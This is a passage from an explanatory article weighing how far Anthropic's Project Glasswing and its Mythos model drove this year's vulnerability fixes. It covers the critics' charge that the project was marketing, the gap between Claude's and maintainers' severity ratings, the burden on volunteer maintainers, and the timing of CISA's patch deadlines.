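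The fixes in October are harder to attribute to Mythos, because several companies had strong models by then and Microsoft credited language models in general. The 442 flaws credited to Anthropic are about 0.5% of those published this year, so its own reports account for almost none of the increase. Its partners' discoveries might account for more, but Cornelißen notes that flaws such companies find and quietly patch in their own products don't appear in the ledger.

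Many of these flaws would have been found even without the announcement, since Mythos was only months ahead of the trend. Anthropic gave its first partners a head start of about five months to find and fix their worst flaws, if the NCSC is right that attacks began to rise in September. That was long enough for Mozilla to patch Firefox, but much too short for open-source maintainers, who by early September had patched 421 of the flaws Anthropic reported to them.

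### Sales, priorities and delay

Some critics think Project Glasswing mainly benefited Anthropic. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, calls it "a fantastic PR move" and objects that the company withheld the details others would need to check its claims. He also criticizes the press for repeating the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. Garrity has wondered whether the project was mostly marketing.

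The evidence partly supports them. Of the flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic also reports that 94.2% of the findings checked by outside firms were real, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers declined to fix. The firms had checked only 6,376 findings, about 17% of the total.

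A company can still profit from a warning that is true. Mozilla wrote patches for 271 flaws, which it had no obvious reason to do if the flaws weren't real. Anthropic also had a reason to keep the details secret, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. More details appear in the ledger as each flaw's disclosure period ends. The critics have commercial interests too, as Garrity's employer sells data about flaws and advertises its products beneath his analysis. Garrity accepts that AI is an effective way to find flaws, but he says the results so far don't match what Anthropic claimed in April.

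The complaint about priorities is stronger. Finding flaws attracted most of the publicity, although fixing them was the bottleneck by May, as Anthropic itself said. The NCSC's report suggests that many victims needed ordinary precautions more than they needed more flaws found. The best reply is that removing flaws and taking precautions are mostly jobs for different people. Microsoft's engineers can't turn on multifactor authentication at a dentist's office, but they can remove flaws from the software the dentist uses. That reply doesn't work for volunteer maintainers, who received thousands of reports and had little time to deal with them.

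Others say the response came too late. Researchers had been measuring the growth of AI hacking for two years, and the three-day deadline takes effect on December 7, about three months after the attacks started to rise. CISA could have set an earlier date, but agencies first had to work out which of their machines outsiders could reach, and a deadline they couldn't meet wouldn't have protected anyone. Cloud companies that now have until March 2027 would have had until January 2028 under the original plan.
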